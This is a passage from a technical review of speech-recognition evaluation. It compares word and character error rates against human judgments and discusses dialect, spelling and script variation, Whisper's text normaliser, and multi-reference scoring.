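Kim and colleagues collected more judgments than all these other studies combined. Their data set has about 36,000 recordings, 21,000 of dictation and 15,000 of voice assistant commands. The recordings average 9.8 words, and a single compact recogniser transcribed them. Annotators listened to the audio, gave about 71,000 ratings on the four-level scale, and made about 36,000 choices between two transcripts.

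The correlation with the ratings was 0.36 for WER and only 0.14 for CER. For the choices between two transcripts, the researchers subtracted one transcript's error rate from the other's, which gave correlations of 0.28 for WER and 0.13 for CER. With so many judgments, chance would normally shift these figures by only about 0.01.

Another result in the same study makes the low figure for CER puzzling. The researchers tested how well the error rates predicted failures in software that interprets voice commands. On 10,000 commands, the correlation with failures to recognise the user's intent was 0.33 for WER and 0.32 for CER. The gaps were equally small in two stricter tests of the software. CER was therefore about as informative as WER on part of this material, at least for predicting whether software would interpret a command correctly.

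Kim and colleagues also published examples in which WER and their embedding metric disagreed most. The WERs below are theirs, and the CERs are calculated from the published sentences, ignoring punctuation and capitalization.

| Reference wording | Recogniser's wording | Effect on meaning | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm | I am | None | 66.7% | 10.5% |
| hot dogs | hotdogs | None | 50.0% | 6.3% |
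| weekly | victory | Changed | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| news | morning | Changed | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| whom | home | Changed | 10.0% | 4.7% |

WER is higher for both harmless differences than for any of the three harmful ones. CER ranks four of these six pairs correctly. The two it gets wrong both involve "home", which shares most of its letters with "whom". These are extreme cases, chosen because WER does badly on them, but they don't help explain why CER does so much worse overall.

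A few very bad transcripts could have distorted Pearson's coefficient, because CER can go higher than WER. If someone says "hi" and the recogniser outputs "hello everybody", WER is 200% and CER is 700%.

Differences in text preparation could also matter. Meta's recogniser adds capitals and punctuation that the references lack. The published WERs clearly don't count these as errors, but Kim and colleagues don't describe how they prepared the text for CER. If the CER calculation included punctuation, an added full stop would give a transcript a CER above zero even when every word was correct.

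The "equal" option may have hurt CER in the paired choices. If two transcripts each contain one harmless error, a rater can call them equal, and WER will often be the same for both. CER will usually differ slightly, and that difference is then noise. CER's finer scale was an advantage in HATS, where raters had to choose.

No direct evidence supports any of these explanations. Computing rank correlations on the same data would test the first, and recalculating CER on text without capitals or punctuation would test the second.

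### Misspellings and wrong words

CER penalises a misspelt word less than a completely different word. This should improve its match with human judgments most for recognisers that misspell words, since readers can usually work out what "rok" means. When a recogniser writes only real words, similar spelling is much weaker evidence of similar meaning.

The results broadly fit this explanation. The Common Voice and HATS-en data both include recognisers that use CTC, a design prone to misspellings, and the French data contain non-words such as "rok". In Betthupferl, where CER does no better than WER, people rated only the output of Whisper, whose decoder tends to produce real words. Every wrong word in Meta's published examples is also a real English word or compound.

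These data sets differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. Splitting HATS-en by recogniser would be a better test. If partial credit for misspellings explains CER's lead, the lead should be larger on pairs that include the CTC system. Sharma and colleagues have released their transcripts, so others could run this test.

Whisper also makes errors whose severity CER underestimates. In an example from Blaschke and colleagues, someone tells everyone to spread out and search for a coin. The Standard German verb is "ausschwärmen", but Whisper wrote "Ausschwärmer" ("swarmers"), which differs by one letter.

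### Does the written reference favour CER?

Besides the written reference, Bañeras Roux and colleagues suggested that the many silent letters in French could explain why their result differed from Meta's.

CER also leads in English, by 11 points, so French spelling is an unlikely explanation. The English results can't show whether the written reference matters, because those raters also worked without audio.

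To calculate the phoneme error rate, software converts the reference and the transcript into speech sounds and counts the differences, so silent letters disappear. With half credit for ties, this metric matched 87% of the unanimous French choices, slightly more than CER's 85.5%. If CER had done well mainly because raters were comparing letters, it should have beaten a metric that ignores spelling. This is some indirect evidence that using a unit smaller than the word matters more than whether that unit is a letter or a sound.

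In the Common Voice study, raters had both the audio and the reference, and CER still matched their judgments better than WER did. Hamed, Hussein and colleagues (2022) withheld the reference in *Benchmarking Evaluation Metrics for Code-Switching Automatic Speech Recognition*. Four bilingual annotators listened to conversations that mixed Egyptian Arabic and English, and made the fewest changes needed for each of 3,903 transcripts to be acceptable. The amount of correction correlated at 0.66 with CER and 0.55 with WER, and CER had the higher correlation in six of the seven recordings.

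This looks like good evidence that CER can also match human judgments better than WER when people judge from audio, but the comparison favours CER. Hamed and colleagues measured the amount of correction in characters, so their human standard is itself a character error rate, and correcting a long word adds more to it than correcting a short one. A standard based on the number of corrected words might have favoured WER.

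CER also ranked two of the three recognisers in the wrong order on the unprocessed text. The annotators' corrections came to 7.9% of characters for one and 13.5% for the other, a large difference in quality. Mixed writing systems probably caused the problem. If the reference has an English word in Arabic letters and the recogniser writes it in Roman letters, the two versions share no characters, so CER counts every character as an error.

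None of these studies varied only the reference. Bañeras Roux and colleagues proposed repeating their experiment with audio in place of the text, which would be a direct test.

### Punctuation, capitals and word length

Thennal D K and colleagues kept punctuation and capitals in the texts for their main results. WER splits text at spaces, so a missing comma makes the whole neighbouring word wrong, while CER counts only one character. The raters' instructions describe punctuation as a minor difference, so this should favour CER.

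A completed sample question from their survey shows that it can also favour WER. The reference is "The stranger placed his sword in its scabbard, and the boy relaxed."

| Transcript | Rating | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 4.77 | 0 | 0 |
| "gabbard" for "scabbard", no comma | 4.21 | 1/12 | 3/67 |
| All words right, no capital, comma or full stop | 4.06 | 3/12 | 3/67 |
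| "scabard" for "scabbard", no capital, comma or full stop | 3.71 | 3/12 | 4/67 |

The rater preferred a transcript with an invented word to one that only lacked a capital and punctuation. WER ranks those two in the same order as the rater, while CER gives them equal scores. CER separates the last two transcripts, which WER ties. With one tie each, both metrics reach a ρ of 0.95.

CER's lead over WER in English grew when the researchers removed punctuation and capitals in a separate test, so neither explains the lead.

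Word length is another possible explanation. Thennal D K and colleagues point out that the amount of grammatical information in a word varies between languages. Malayalam is agglutinative, so speakers add a series of affixes to a root, each usually with its own function. A single word can express what takes several words in English, and one wrong affix makes the whole word an error under WER. CER's advantage over WER should therefore be larger in Malayalam than in English.

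The data support this claim on one measure and contradict it on the other. In the correlations with raw scores, CER's lead over WER is 0.066 in Malayalam and 0.017 in English. In the rank correlations, its lead is smaller in Malayalam, at 0.038, than in the other two languages. Correcting for disagreement between raters doesn't change that order. With 50 sentences per language, the study is too small to settle the question.

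### When one letter reverses the meaning

Partial credit for similar spelling can be dangerous because recognisers tend to confuse words that sound alike, and those words often share letters. A11y Paradise's *Character Error Rate*, an entry in an accessibility glossary, gives "not" and "now" as an example. Suppose a patient says "the drug is not working":

| Transcript | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
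| the drug is now working | 1/5 | 1/23 |
| the drug is not helping | 1/5 | 4/23 |

The first transcript reverses the meaning, while the second roughly keeps it. Both have the same WER, but CER is four times as high for the second, so anyone choosing by CER would pick the first, even though it is the dangerous one.

In other cases both metrics give the worse transcript the lower error rate. *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two transcripts of a 12-word sentence from a TED talk, containing the words "you have not changed the story". One recogniser left out "not", which reversed the meaning. The other kept every word but added a harmless "uh, well" at the beginning. WER is 8.3% for the first transcript and 16.7% for the second. Ignoring punctuation, CER is 6.5% and 12.9%, so it also rates the second transcript about twice as bad as the first.

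Such cases are consistent with the HATS results, because a metric can match most human choices between transcripts and still misjudge a few serious errors. In the French data, on 6% of the pairs where every rater agreed, CER gave the better score to the transcript they had rejected. The raters' agreement doesn't show how serious those mistakes were.

### The case for reporting both

Sharma and colleagues recommend CER as the default metric, with an embedding metric as a second check. Thennal D K and colleagues also recommend CER as the primary metric, or at least reporting it alongside WER. Their evidence is good for only one task, choosing between different recognisers' transcripts of the same recording. For predicting how people's ratings of one recogniser's output vary from sentence to sentence, the Betthupferl data give no reason to prefer CER, and Meta's data favour WER. Meta's result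 may be an artefact, but its study is the only one of these that covers voice commands, so dropping WER for voice assistants would be premature.

Reporting both is cheap, since the same program can calculate them from the same texts. It also shows how badly wrong the wrong words are. Sharma and colleagues give both rates for their four recognisers on LibriSpeech:

| Recogniser | WER | CER | CER divided by WER |
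|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleSR | 8.22% | 4.12% | 0.50 |
| Whisper-base | 5.17% | 1.93% | 0.37 |
| Wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 3.28% | 0.97% | 0.30 |
| CRDNN-RNNLM | 3.10% | 1.26% | 0.41 |

An English word and the space after it take up five or six characters on average. If the ratio of character error rate to word error rate is 0.30, each word error involves one or two wrong characters on average, and at 0.50 it involves nearly three. The ratio tends to be lower for a recogniser that misspells words than for one that replaces or omits whole words.

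The order of the last two recognisers depends on the metric. CRDNN-RNNLM makes slightly fewer word errors, but the CTC system gets fewer characters wrong. This fits their designs, because CRDNN-RNNLM uses a language model to choose between candidate transcripts. A person might find the CTC system's misspellings easier to understand than CRDNN-RNNLM's errors, but a program searching for exact words would miss every misspelled word.

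## Which valid transcriptions are counted as errors?

A transcript can differ from its reference in spelling, spacing, script, number format, grammar or wording and still be correct. Whisper often produced such alternatives when transcribing the Betthupferl dialect stories. Blaschke and colleagues give separate percentages for different kinds of words, and a weighted average of these suggests that about 74% of the words matched the reference, 9% were valid alternatives and 17% were real errors. So roughly a third of the mismatches were acceptable German, but WER counts every mismatch as an error.

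### Spelling, spacing and numbers

Both versions in each row below are reasonable transcripts of the same speech. The "colour" sentence comes from Thennal D K and colleagues, the numeral comes from *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026), and the rest are more of the harmless mismatches published by Kim and colleagues. All the WERs are from the papers. The CERs below the first row were calculated from the published sentences, ignoring capitals and sentence punctuation.

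| Difference | Reference | Output | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional spelling, punctuation, capital | The colour drained from his face; he immediately apologised. | The color drained from his face. He immediately apologized. | 44.4% | 6.7% |
| Regional spelling | (12 words) four thousand kilometres | (12 words) four thousand kilometers | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| Word boundary | keep time zones in mind for the next zoom call | keep timezones in mind for the next zoom call | 20.0% | 2.2% |
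| Title | hey portal play mister blue sky | hey portal play mr blue sky | 16.7% | 12.9% |
| Numeral | twenty percent environmental | 20 percent environmental | 33.3% | 21.4% |

Spelling causes only two of the four word errors in the "colour" sentence. The other two come from the semicolon attached to "face" and the capital in "He". Without punctuation and capitals, the WER would be 2/9, or 22.2%.

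Joining two reference words counts as two errors, because it replaces one word and deletes the other. Writing "hotdogs" in the four-word sentence "I smell hot dogs" therefore gave a WER of 50%. Mishearing "hot dogs" as "hot docks" would be only one error, for a WER of 25%. Splitting a word also counts as two errors, as when the contraction "I'm" is written out as "I am".

CER is usually much lower than WER for these differences, but it handles numerals badly. Turning "twenty" into "20" takes six character edits, while turning it into "thirty" takes three. CER therefore penalizes the wrong number half as much as the right number written in digits, while WER penalizes both equally.

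In *Lenient Evaluation of Japanese Speech Recognition*, Karita, Sproat and Ishikawa (2023) consider "adviser" and "advisor" interchangeable, but note that one could argue that a mismatch between British and American spelling is an error. A text that requires British spelling should use it consistently, with "neighbour" as well as "flavour".

### Scripts and joined words

Japanese writers can often choose between kanji and kana. Thennal D K and colleagues give an example of two versions of a sentence that differ only in whether "wife" is written as 妻 or つま. The difference is two edits in 21 characters, for a CER of 9.5%. The WER is 100%, because Japanese has no spaces between words and the calculation treats the whole sentence as one word.

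Karita and colleagues measured the effect of such choices on three test sets from Google, using its neural recognisers of the time. Accepting other valid spellings lowered CER by 2.4 to 3.1 percentage points. On voice searches, CER fell from 9.62% to 7.20%, so about a quarter of the apparent errors came from valid differences in spelling. Three trained raters checked the alternatives for 913 phrases from YouTube videos and found more than 95% of them valid.

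Whether a spelling is valid can depend on the sentence. The Japanese word *umai*, written in kana, can mean "tasty" or "skilful", but each meaning has its own kanji. A recogniser that transcribes "the ramen is *umai*" with the kanji for "skilful" has made a real mistake.

CER can also be high when the transcription and the reference use different scripts. Thennal D K and colleagues compare the Chinese sentence for "I know many Chinese people" in simplified and traditional characters. Three of its eight characters differ, so the CER is 37.5%, and the WER is again 100%.

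Three more of their pairs differ mainly in where words begin and end:

| Language | One version | Other version | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | rorohiko ("computer") | roro hiko | 40.0% | 4.2% |
| Kannada | elli iddāre ("where are") | elliddāre | 66.7% | 11.1% |
| Malayalam | koṭukkāmennāyirunnu | koṭukkāṁ ennāyirunnu | 75.0% | 9.1% |

The Māori sentence has five words and the Kannada one has three, and each has two word errors. The Malayalam sentence has four words and three errors because its two versions also spell "five" differently. Thennal D K and colleagues chose all these sentences to show how far WER and CER can diverge, so the scores aren't typical of ordinary test sets.

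The Kannada phrase also loses a vowel when the words join. This is sandhi, a change in sound where words or parts of words meet. Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, list it with other sources of valid variation, including vowel signs, loanwords, regional pronunciations and numerals. They asked experienced transcribers to correct a recogniser's output in 22 Indian languages, then compared the corrected texts with the original human transcripts. The average WER between the two was 20.4%. Some of that came from human mistakes and unclear audio, but much came from spelling differences.

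### Dialect grammar in Betthupferl

Blaschke and colleagues had an annotator mark how the Standard German reference differed from a transcript written in dialect spelling. The annotator covered one story from each of the seven regions, about 4,200 words in 305 sentences in total. The researchers then sorted the words in Whisper large-v3's output into matches, valid alternatives and errors.

They accepted four kinds of alternative transcription: other correct spellings, other translations of a dialect word, wording closer to the dialect but acceptable at least in informal Standard German, and wording more standard than the reference but still faithful to the audio. The table gives their full results.

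| Difference between dialect and Standard German | Words affected | Sentences affected | Matches | Valid alternatives | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical word) | 45% | 97% | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Pronunciation or word form | 47% | 96% | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Word splitting | 4% | 41% | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| Determiner before a name | 3% | 29% | 10% | 77% | 13% |
| Word choice | 2% | 23% | 8% | 30% | 63% |
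| Verb phrase construction | 1% | 7% | 13% | 23% | 63% |
| Word order | 1% | 6% | 0% | 82% | 18% |
| Dropped or fused pronoun | under 0.5% | 5% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Possessive | under 0.5% | 2% | 0% | 57% | 43% |
| Other | 1% | 8% | 27% | 47% | 27% |

A word can have more than one difference, so the rows overlap, and rounding stops some of them from adding up to 100%.

A single valid phrase can add several errors, as in the story about the lost coin. The reference has "Mathildas Geldstück" ("Mathilda's coin"). Whisper kept the speaker's wording, "der Mathilda ihr Geldstück" (literally "the Mathilda her coin"), which is acceptable in informal German. WER counts this as one substitution and two insertions against two reference words.

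The same sentence ends with a threat to show everyone what's what. The speaker used an idiom about where Barthel fetches the cider, but the reference has the ordinary phrase "wo es langgeht". Whisper's only real mistake in transcribing the idiom was writing the name as "Badl", but WER counts five errors.

Where the dialect and Standard German differed in word order, the output never matched the reference, even though 82% of it was valid. These differences affected only about 1% of words, so they added less than one percentage point to the overall share of valid alternatives. Determiners before names added a little over two points. Valid alternatives made up only 4% of the output for identical words and 5% for words that differed only in pronunciation or form, but these words were so common that they added about four points.

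Determiners before names make up only 3% of the words but appear in 29% of the sentences. This helps explain why Whisper scored 3.9 out of 5 for meaning on the dialect recordings despite a mean WER of 31%.

Dialect word choices usually led to real errors (63% of the time), as did differences in verb phrases. Whisper may not have learned many dialect words, but it can still transcribe an unfamiliar word order correctly. Wrong word boundaries caused 27% of all the errors and, unlike "hotdogs", were not acceptable spellings.

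The figures for the rarer constructions are imprecise. Word order differences appeared in about 18 sentences and possessives in about six.

### Swiss German speech and written minutes

Swiss German has only one tense for past events, the perfect, while Standard German also has a preterite. A recogniser writing Standard German therefore has to choose between the two, and Dolev and colleagues found that Whisper switched between them in the same passage. An interviewee described her morning entirely in the perfect. Whisper kept that tense for getting up ("dann bin ich richtig aufgestanden") but used the preterite for taking a shower ("ich ging duschen"). If the reference had "ich bin duschen gegangen", Whisper's version would have a WER of 50%, although both mean "I went to shower".

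Dolev and colleagues also tested Whisper on speeches in the parliament of the canton of Bern. The references for these recordings come from the official minutes, whose writers tidied up what people said. One speaker said "und das isch schlächt" ("and that is bad"). Whisper correctly wrote "Und das ist schlecht", but the minutes left out "und". The extra word counts as one error against three reference words, which gives a WER of 0.33.

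Other speeches show larger changes:

| Change in the minutes | Whisper | Minutes | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was in operation" became "was operated" | Während acht Jahren war es in Betrieb. | Während acht Jahren wurde es betrieben. | 0.50 |
| "in God's name" became "really" | (4 words) in Gottes Namen auch mit dem Finanziellen zu tun. | (4 words) auch wirklich mit dem finanziellen Aspekt zu tun. | 0.42 |
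| "you already know from Roman times" changed its order and form of address | Ihr wisst schon von den Römerzeiten her, | Aus Römerzeiten wissen Sie schon: | 1.40 |

In another sentence, the speaker mentioned experiments, but the minutes refer to failed experiments. A recogniser could match that reference only by adding a word that nobody said.

For SwissDial, a separate collection, speakers translated Standard German sentences into their own dialects and recorded them. One sentence begins with "derzeit" ("currently"). The St Gallen speaker said "zur Ziit", the Bernese speaker said "momentan", and a third speaker said "derziit". All three have close equivalents in Standard German, but only the third matches the reference when rendered word for word in Standard German. The St Gallen version would get two errors and the Bernese version one.

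### Penalties that average out and penalties that don't

A sentence's WER can be split into real errors, R, and penalties for valid alternatives, P. If P is unrelated to both R and people's ratings, it lowers WER's correlation with the ratings just as the raters' own errors do, multiplying it by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_P^2}}$$

If real errors vary between sentences with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the penalties for valid transcriptions vary with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation with human judgments would be multiplied by 0.89. A correlation of 0.65 would fall to 0.58, and adding more sentences to the test set wouldn't restore it.

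Random penalties distort comparisons between whole systems much less. With the same standard deviation of 10 points, the average penalty over 1,000 independent sentences has a standard error of only 0.3 points. If two recognisers are equally likely to choose the reference's wording, their penalties nearly cancel out. The penalties don't cancel out, even on a very large test set, if one recogniser always writes "20" and the other always writes "twenty".

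Ordinary WER makes recognition of Malayalam and Tamil look worse than it is relative to Gujarati and Marathi. When Bhogale and colleagues counted every accepted spelling as correct, WER fell by an average of 13.9 points for Malayalam and 14.4 for Tamil, but by only 5.4 for Gujarati and 5.3 for Marathi. Hindi has fairly standard spelling, but its WER still fell by 5.8 points because the language has many loanwords.

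The penalties also differed between systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average WER 18.1 points higher than a version of Nvidia's Canary fine-tuned for Indian languages. Accepting all valid spellings reduced the gap to 11.5 points, and for Tamil alone it fell from 17.4 to 4.3. Canary still had the lower WER, but much of its lead had come from the fact that its spellings matched the reference.

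*Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of the same 22 languages, gives a rough idea of how much freedom writers have. Its lists of acceptable forms, checked by 133 annotators, averaged 1.5 forms per word. The average was 1.8 for Malayalam and 1.7 for Tamil, compared with 1.5 for Gujarati and 1.4 for Marathi.

A recogniser can learn a spelling convention in training that differs from the one used in a test set. Hamed (2026), in *What Is in a WER?*, compared Whisper models on Sudanese Arabic, which has no standard spelling. Three of the models had been trained on television speech transcribed with *wa* ("and") as a separate word. The annotators of the main test set usually attached *wa* to the next word, so each separate *wa* could count as two errors. Automatically attaching *wa* to the next word lowered WER by 4.9 to 5.9 points for these three models, but by less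 than one point for models without Sudanese training.

With other spelling differences removed as well, WER fell by 10.8 to 12.7 points for the Sudanese-trained models and by 4.9 to 7.1 for the others. One Sudanese-trained model went from 5.2 points behind Whisper large-v3 to 0.4 points ahead. Neither difference was statistically significant, but someone choosing by the published WER would have picked a different model than someone choosing by the adjusted WER.

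The Bernese minutes may have had a similar effect. A recogniser trained on them had a WER of 27.8%, against 29.5% for Whisper large-v3. Dolev and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to depart from the speech as the minutes do. The difference is one word in 59, so learning to omit a few words such as "und" could account for it.

### Where people disagree about what is valid

In the mock interviews, Whisper often left out words that Dolev and colleagues had kept in their references. It shortened "Halt irgend so eine Einschlafmeditation von einer Person" to "Eine Einschlafmeditation von einer Person". The three omitted words, roughly "just some sort of", made the phrase casual and vague, and leaving them out gives a WER of 37.5%. Dolev and colleagues call the result more concise and note that such particles have little influence on the overall meaning.

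In another omission, an interviewee said "und darum ist es ein bisschen beides" ("and so it's a bit of both"), and Whisper wrote "Darum ist es beides" ("So it's both"). Dropping "und" changes almost nothing, but dropping "ein bisschen" makes the statement firmer, so this omission is harder to excuse. A reader who wants clean notes might still accept Whisper's version, though a linguist would reject it.

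People also disagree about whether a transcript should correct the speaker's grammar. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) studied the speech of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester with non-standard British accents. It treats writing "they were" for "they was", or "going to" for "gonna", as much less serious than writing "gun" for "gum". But someone who needs a strictly verbatim record, such as a police interviewer, may want the speaker's own grammar.

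Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024) warn in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* that replacing features of African American English with standard grammar may misrepresent the speaker. One transcription company instructed its workers to follow English grammar conventions while preserving the integrity of the speech. That instruction doesn't make clear whether they should keep a speaker's "they was" or change it to "they were".

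Heuser and colleagues collected four professional human transcripts of the same ten hours of interviews and scored them against each other, which gave WERs of about 10% to 20%. Some differences were probably mishearings or typing mistakes. Of the three kinds of difference the researchers tested, whether to keep fillers, repetitions and false starts explained the most disagreement, followed by dialect grammar. Contractions and reduced forms such as "gonna" explained very little. Using a different human transcript as the reference could change a recogniser's WER by about 5 percentage points.

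Even so, valid alternatives don't explain every mismatch. Harrington and colleagues found that 88.5% of the substitutions in their transcripts changed the meaning, although they counted even "didn't know" becoming "don't know" as a change in meaning. They also made their reference by correcting the recogniser's own output by hand. This probably kept many harmless spelling differences out of the count, because a reviewer has no reason to change an acceptable spelling.

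Whether a valid transcription counts as an error sometimes depends on the transcript's purpose. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested dictation, where the text goes straight into a message, and deliberately counted "seven" as an error if the user wanted "7". The speaker read 106 prepared messages but sometimes repeated or corrected words, so the researchers made one reference of the intended text and another of the words spoken. The two references differed in 4.2% of words.

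That difference is large compared with the scores. On quiet recordings, ElevenLabs's recogniser had a WER of 12.8% against the intended text, but 5.1% with a setting that removes fillers, repetitions and false starts. Some of the errors counted in the higher score are therefore words the speaker actually said.

For people who stutter, the choice of reference transcript can change which system ranks first. Toyin and colleagues scored 11 recognisers on 3,430 recordings of stuttered speech, once against everything the speakers said, including repetitions (the verbatim reference), and once against what they meant to say (the intended reference). An Nvidia CTC model had the lowest WER on the verbatim reference, at 17.2%, but came fifth on the intended one, at 27.4%. Canary came first on the intended reference, at 13.9%, and second on the verbatim one, at 22.0%. A speech therapist looking for the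 sounds that cause difficulty would want the CTC model's transcript, while a person dictating an article would probably prefer Canary's.

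## Can normalisation or several references remove the unfair penalties?

Both methods remove many unfair penalties, but few researchers have checked whether the new scores match people's judgments better. The two direct tests of the best-known normaliser, released with Whisper, gave opposite results. Developers of multi-reference methods mostly report lower error rates, which extra references produce automatically.

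### What Whisper's normaliser does

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced Whisper, list twelve steps for English. The main ones would change this invented example as follows:

| After this step | Reference | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Um I'm paying ten thousand pounds for the colour scheme. | I am paying £10,000 for the color scheme. |
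| Lower case, no fillers | i'm paying ten thousand pounds for the colour scheme. | i am paying £10,000 for the color scheme. |
| Contractions written out | i am paying ten thousand pounds for the colour scheme. | (no change) |
| No commas in numbers, no full stops | i am paying ten thousand pounds for the colour scheme | i am paying £10000 for the color scheme |
| Amounts in digits | i am paying £10000 for the colour scheme | (no change) |
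| American spelling | i am paying £10000 for the color scheme | (no change) |

The WER falls from 60% (six errors in ten words) to zero. Other steps delete accents, leftover symbols and anything in brackets. No step joins or splits compounds, so "hot dogs" and "hotdogs" still differ.

Radford and colleagues wrote the normalisation rules by looking for harmless differences that raised Whisper's WER. They warn that the rules may therefore suit Whisper's style better than other recognisers' styles.

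The simplest normalisation steps can account for most of the reduction in WER. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), lowercasing the text and removing punctuation reduced the average WER from 21.8% to 11.3%. Whisper's other normalisation rules, with some additions for German, lowered it only to 10.2%.

For *mu-bench*, Li and Ray (2026) ran six commercial recognisers on phone calls to an AI banking agent in English, Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin. Of the 20,357 transcripts that differed from the reference before normalisation, Whisper's normaliser made only 23% identical to it. For example, one reference has "Ashley dot Brown at email dot com" where a recogniser wrote "ashley.brown@email.com". The normaliser turns the recogniser's version into "ashley brown email com", which still counts as three deletions in seven words.

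For languages other than English, Radford and colleagues provide only five basic normalisation steps, with no rules for numbers, contractions or spelling. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) points out that the Open ASR Leaderboard and Nvidia's multilingual evaluations still rely on these steps. A German recogniser's "20" therefore still counts as an error where the reference has "zwanzig".

### Scripts in which the marks are vowels

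One of the five basic steps replaces every mark, symbol and punctuation character with a space. This removes the vowel signs of Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam, because Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a code and a category, classes them as marks. The Finnish "ä" is kept because the normaliser first combines the letter and its dots into a single character, which Unicode classes as a letter.

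In Hindi, दिन (*din*, "day") and दान (*dān*, "donation") differ only in the vowel sign. The normaliser replaces that sign with a space, so both words become "द न". Confusing them therefore doesn't count as an error, and the single reference word counts as two, which lowers the sentence's WER further.

Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, measured the effect on Whisper small and on versions fine-tuned for each language:

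| Language | Drop in WER, original model | Drop in WER, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Finnish | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Hindi | 21.9 points | 10.7 points |
| Tamil | 41.5 points | 21.3 points |
| Malayalam | 152.2 points | 34.1 points |

Part of each drop is legitimate, because normalisation also removes punctuation, but the English and Finnish figures suggest that this accounts for only a few points. Thai also loses vowel signs. Manohar and colleagues collected no human ratings. They recommend that native speakers and linguists write the normalisation rules for each language.

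### Two tests against human raters

Thennal D K and colleagues applied Whisper's English rules to their Common Voice transcripts and recalculated the correlations with their raters' scores. They had reason to expect an improvement, since they cite a 2019 study of Arabic dialects as evidence that normalisation helps. All four correlations fell:

| Measure | WER, raw | WER, normalised | CER, raw | CER, normalised |
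|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with ratings | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

Thennal D K and colleagues note only that CER still leads and don't discuss the fall. The most likely cause is that the raters were judging things the normaliser removes. The information sheet asked them to consider punctuation along with legibility and grammar, and they saw the transcripts with their original capitals and punctuation. The sample question about the stranger's sword shows what can happen:

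| Transcript | Rating | WER, normalised | CER, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 4.77 | 0 | 0 |
| "gabbard" for "scabbard", no comma | 4.21 | 1/12 | 2/65 |
| All words right, no capital, comma or full stop | 4.06 | 0 | 0 |
| "scabard" for "scabbard", no capital, comma or full stop | 3.71 | 1/12 | 1/65 |

After normalisation, both metrics rank the third transcript ahead of the second, which lowers the rank correlation with this rater from 0.95 to 0.45 for WER and to 0.21 for CER. The rater scored the third transcript 0.71 below the first, far more than the suggested deduction of about 0.1 for missing punctuation.

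New ties are a weaker explanation. If a metric ties the best two of four transcripts with each other and the worst two with each other, but is otherwise right, the rank correlation is still 0.89. If it ties all four, the correlation is undefined, and software might record it as zero. Ties between all four would have to occur on about half of the 50 recordings to lower WER's rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.36. Ties also can't easily explain why WER accounts for 10% of the variation in ratings, down from 28%, because a difference of 0.1 between two scores hardly affects the correlation with ratings.

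Formatting may also have indicated which recogniser produced a transcript. CTC models such as XLSR-53 and MMS usually write without capitals or punctuation. If they also made the worst word errors, the missing capitals raised raw WER on transcripts that people disliked for other reasons. Raw WER would then have matched the ratings better by coincidence, and normalisation would have removed that advantage. The ratings are public, so anyone could check this by comparing only transcripts with the same formatting. Showing new raters the normalised text would be a better test.

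In Li and Ray's study, normalisation improved the match. One native speaker per language judged whether each transcript had no error, a minor error or a significant error, for 1,847 transcripts in all. The researchers then treated any remaining difference from the reference as a predicted significant error. They tried raw text, Whisper's rules, and a language model that rewrites the hypothesis in the reference's format. The counts below follow from their published precision and recall:

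| Text | False alarms | Significant errors missed (of 263) | Kappa | Kappa, best WER threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | about 1,140 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Whisper's rules | about 710 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Language model | about 290 | 12 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Some of the false alarms were minor errors rather than unfair penalties. The last column uses the WER threshold that best fits the raters' labels instead of "any difference". On that fairer comparison, Whisper's rules add only 0.07 to kappa, while the language model roughly doubles it.

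The language model needs the reference because the right format can depend on what the speaker said. In Spanish, "52" may stand for "cinco dos" (five two) or "cincuenta y dos" (fifty-two). In Mandarin, two spellings of the name Yǔfán sound identical and either is acceptable, but the words for "business" and "buy wheat" also sound identical, and confusing them is a real mistake. With the reference available, the model can rewrite a real error into the correct text, as it did with 12 of the 263 significant errors. Li and Ray also tried having the model normalise each text without the other. This hid 8 significant errors and created new mismatches, for example by expanding "52" one way in the reference and the other way in the hypothesis.

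The two studies are compatible, because they asked people different things. Li and Ray's raters had to ignore differences that didn't change the meaning, except in names, codes and similar details, while Thennal D K and colleagues' raters had to rank transcripts that differed only in punctuation. Normalisation should improve the match with human judgments when people don't care about what it removes and worsen it when they do, as caption readers probably do about full stops.

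### Why more references always lower the score

The simplest form of multi-reference scoring compares the hypothesis with each reference r in a set R and keeps the lowest result:

$$\text{WER}_{\text{multi}}=\min_{r\in R}\text{WER}_r$$

Adding a reference, even a bad one, can only lower this minimum or leave it unchanged. If one transcriber misheard "fifteen" as "fifty", a recogniser that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

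Keeping the lowest WER from several references can reduce the score a lot without any gain in accuracy. If a sentence's WER is normally distributed across equally good references, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest of five results will on average be 11.6 points below their mean. A lower score also doesn't imply a better correlation with human ratings. If every transcript's WER fell by 20 points, the correlation with any set of ratings would stay the same.

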